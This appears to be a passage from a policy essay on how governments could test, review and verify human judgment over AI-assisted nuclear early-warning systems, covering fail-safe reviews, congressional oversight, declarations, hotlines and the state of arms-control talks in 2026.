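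Very short reviews are more informative, especially if they are equally short for easy and difficult events. An expert can recognize a scheduled space launch in five seconds, but that isn't enough time to call a radar site.

Inspectors should use these signs to decide where to look, not as targets to be met. If a commander learns that an inspector wants to see dissent in 2 percent of cases, the records will probably soon show that rate.

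### Who could judge

The center's own staff know the system best, but both they and the developers have an interest in seeing it pass. The Pentagon's operational test office, which would get much of this work under the Senate draft that Liang describes, is at least separate from the people who build and run the software.

A credible test team would need people who understand advanced AI and people who understand nuclear operations, all with security clearances and no stake in the result. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, points out that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI (*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, 17 September 2026).

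NTI calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct "AI-informed" fail-safe reviews. A *fail-safe review* is a periodic, independent examination of how a country's nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. NTI argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is used. NTI also wants governments to find out where AI is already in use.

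The United States has done two such reviews. In the early 1990s Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to chair an independent committee on the nuclear command and control system. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says that the committee identified improvements that the government later made, and that nobody repeated the review for three decades.

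Congress ordered the second review in the fiscal 2022 defense act. The Pentagon's 2022 announcement included "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems", so the review covered the part of the chain where false alarms arise. The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers examined AI or whether anyone acted on them.

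The review is probably already out of date on AI, whatever it contained. In March 2026 the commander of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. A review every 30 years suits locks and switches, but software that changes every few months needs regular tests. A fail-safe review could check that those tests exist and are hard enough.

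A new review would also have to look at different safeguards. NTI's examples of fail-safe measures are coded locks on weapons, physical safety switches and the rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon. These measures, like the codes that launch crews check, would not stop a President who believes a false warning from ordering a launch. NTI includes guarding against false warnings in the purpose of a review, and a measure such as a separate sensor channel would serve that purpose.

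### What Congress and its auditors can do

Congress can order a review, pay for it and demand the results in a classified session. It can also write testing into law, though the fiscal 2027 defense bill was still unsettled in the fall. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging lawmakers to include strong protections. Kelly's provision is again a rule about the final decision, so even if it passes, it won't by itself require anyone to test a warning crew.

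GAO, which audits for Congress, examined missile warning in its 1981 report on NORAD. A statute on nuclear programs, published on GovInfo, also requires the head of GAO to check certain reports periodically for accuracy and completeness and to summarize the findings for the defense committees. Checking whether officers reject false alarms is a different task, which Congress would have to request specifically. GAO would need the raw test records for it, because a summary from the center could leave out failed attempts.

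Secrecy limits how far outsiders can check these tests. They can't see the scenarios, so they can't judge whether the false alarms were hard to spot. They also can't compare the tested software with the version in service, read the conference scripts, or repeat the test. Some results are dangerous to publish, since a figure for how often crews reject real attacks could help someone planning one.

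Officials could still publish a good deal. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater printed the number of warning conferences of each type, and those counts didn't reveal what any sensor could detect. A comparable public statement today might give the number of injected false alarms, how many involved a shared fault, how many the crews confirmed, who ran the test and when the software last changed. The figures on missed attacks could go to cleared members of Congress. If a government refuses to publish even the number of tests, an assessor should record its pledge as unverified.

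### What other states could know

Russia and China would learn little from even an exemplary American test, because they would have to take the results on trust. Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Missiles are large, take years to build and sit in silos that satellites can photograph. Software has no visible size, anyone with access can copy it, and a state could show inspectors one version and install another an hour later. Letting a rival study the real code would reveal how to deceive the system. Inspecting the code also can't establish whether people use their judgment, which is what the pledge concerns.

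*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by the Indian research institute Observer Research Foundation, reports that states without nuclear weapons see the inability to verify how far a rival has integrated AI as a danger in itself, because it gives everyone a reason to assume the worst. Traditional verification is out of reach for now, so the remaining options are measures that make a state's claims more informative or a misunderstanding less likely.

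**Declarations** are the easiest. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states publish their strategies for integrating AI, perhaps with an endorsement from the UN Security Council. They note that its five permanent members broadly accept human control as an unwritten norm but have never jointly declared it at a high level. Another promise would add little, but a description of the process would let others ask questions about it. India has publicly described a political council that alone can authorize nuclear use and an executive council that supplies the information, so others can at least ask what software the executive council relies on.

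The exact wording of a declaration can also be informative. In 2024, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That is reassuring about 2024, but "currently" does not rule out replacing the human later.

Some officials from states without nuclear weapons also object to declarations. According to Su and colleagues, they worry that praising human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Such objections led the United States to leave the principle of human control out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. Wording limited to preventing mistaken warnings might avoid this problem, since it would leave open whether a deliberate launch could be justified.

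**Shared definitions** take longer to agree on, and Russia has used the lack of them as a reason not to negotiate. Su and colleagues suggest that states start with the specific features of AI systems they find destabilizing and go through command functions one by one. This seems more promising than trying again to define "meaningful human control". Two rivals might agree that a model that retrains itself while in use is dangerous in a warning center, even if they can't agree on what control is.

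Exchanges on test practice seem the most worthwhile option. A state can explain how it injects false alarms, how many it uses and whether it includes shared faults, all without disclosing what its sensors detect. Su and colleagues cite nuclear-armed states' earlier cooperation on coded locks for weapons as a model. Both sides also have an unusually good incentive to take part, because each is safer if the other reliably rejects false alarms, and neither gives up any weapons. A state could lie about its tests, but it would gain little by doing so, and its engineers might still learn something from the other side's methods.

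One objection is that AI changes too fast for any such understanding to last. Perry World House answers that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that keep changing for years, not months. This argument is convincing for an agreement about procedures, such as testing every new version before use, but an agreement about particular models would become outdated much faster.

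Crisis hotlines provide no verification, and their value depends on what people say over them. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, and in 2013 they agreed on a separate link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues suggest dedicated lines for AI-related operations, particularly between India and Pakistan.

A simple denial would be almost useless during an alarm. An attacker and an innocent government would both say "we have launched nothing", so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A specific message that can be checked is much more useful. If the caller says that a research rocket left a named site four minutes ago and will come down in the sea, the warning center can compare that with its own radar track. The line should therefore reach the warning center as well as the leader's office. In 1995, Norway's notice of its rocket launch never reached the Russian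 radar crew.

A missile fired between India and Pakistan could land before anyone finished a hotline call, so the hotline would be more useful beforehand, for announcing tests and exercises or for admitting that a warning system has malfunctioned and that the other side may see precautions. It could also help with forged evidence. Su and colleagues report that AI-generated fake videos and other disinformation spread during the two countries' conflict in May 2025.

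States could also regulate conduct instead of software. Su and colleagues cite the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, both between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set rules for behavior but not equipment. A similar agreement on nuclear warning might forbid jamming another country's early-warning satellites or planting false data in its warning systems. The targeted country could detect some violations but might struggle to prove who was responsible.

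### Where the talks stood in late 2026

Formal arms control was weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed outcome. Perry World House finds that, as the risks grow, governments with nuclear weapons are putting their money into deterrence and not into cooperation. The Arms Control Association noted in July that the major nuclear powers were not in active talks on human control.

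Most of the activity was unofficial. In April, NTI gathered 25 experts and officials to discuss dialogue between the United States and China, and a Chinese specialist spoke about the obstacles to talks on nuclear weapons and AI. In November, Perry World House started a project to identify measures that both governments might accept.

The subject was on the UN General Assembly's agenda for 2026, but neither resolution 80/23 nor the December appeal by the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons provides a way to check compliance.

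It isn't clear where official talks would take place. Su and colleagues consider a new forum unrealistic. Meetings of the five recognized nuclear powers exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and the talks on autonomous weapons fall under a convention on conventional arms. Su and colleagues suggest developing ideas at the international summits on military AI and in the working groups of an American-led disarmament initiative, and perhaps later in a UN expert group.

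Fail-safe reviews avoid the problem because a state can conduct one alone, without a treaty, negotiation or verification. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, calls adopting them worldwide the best way to reduce the risk of a nuclear blunder. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from APLN, a network of Asian and Pacific policy figures, lists workshops with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. In February 2026, 75 senior figures from around the world called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. The list of workshops does not include Russia, although Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, signed a similar appeal in 2023.

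The same independence makes a review weak evidence for anyone else, since a government can keep the results to itself or announce that its review found no problems. The US government could make its own review more convincing by publishing the method and the number of injected false alarms. It could then ask other governments for the same information. Some would refuse, but asking requires neither an agreed definition of human control nor a new forum.
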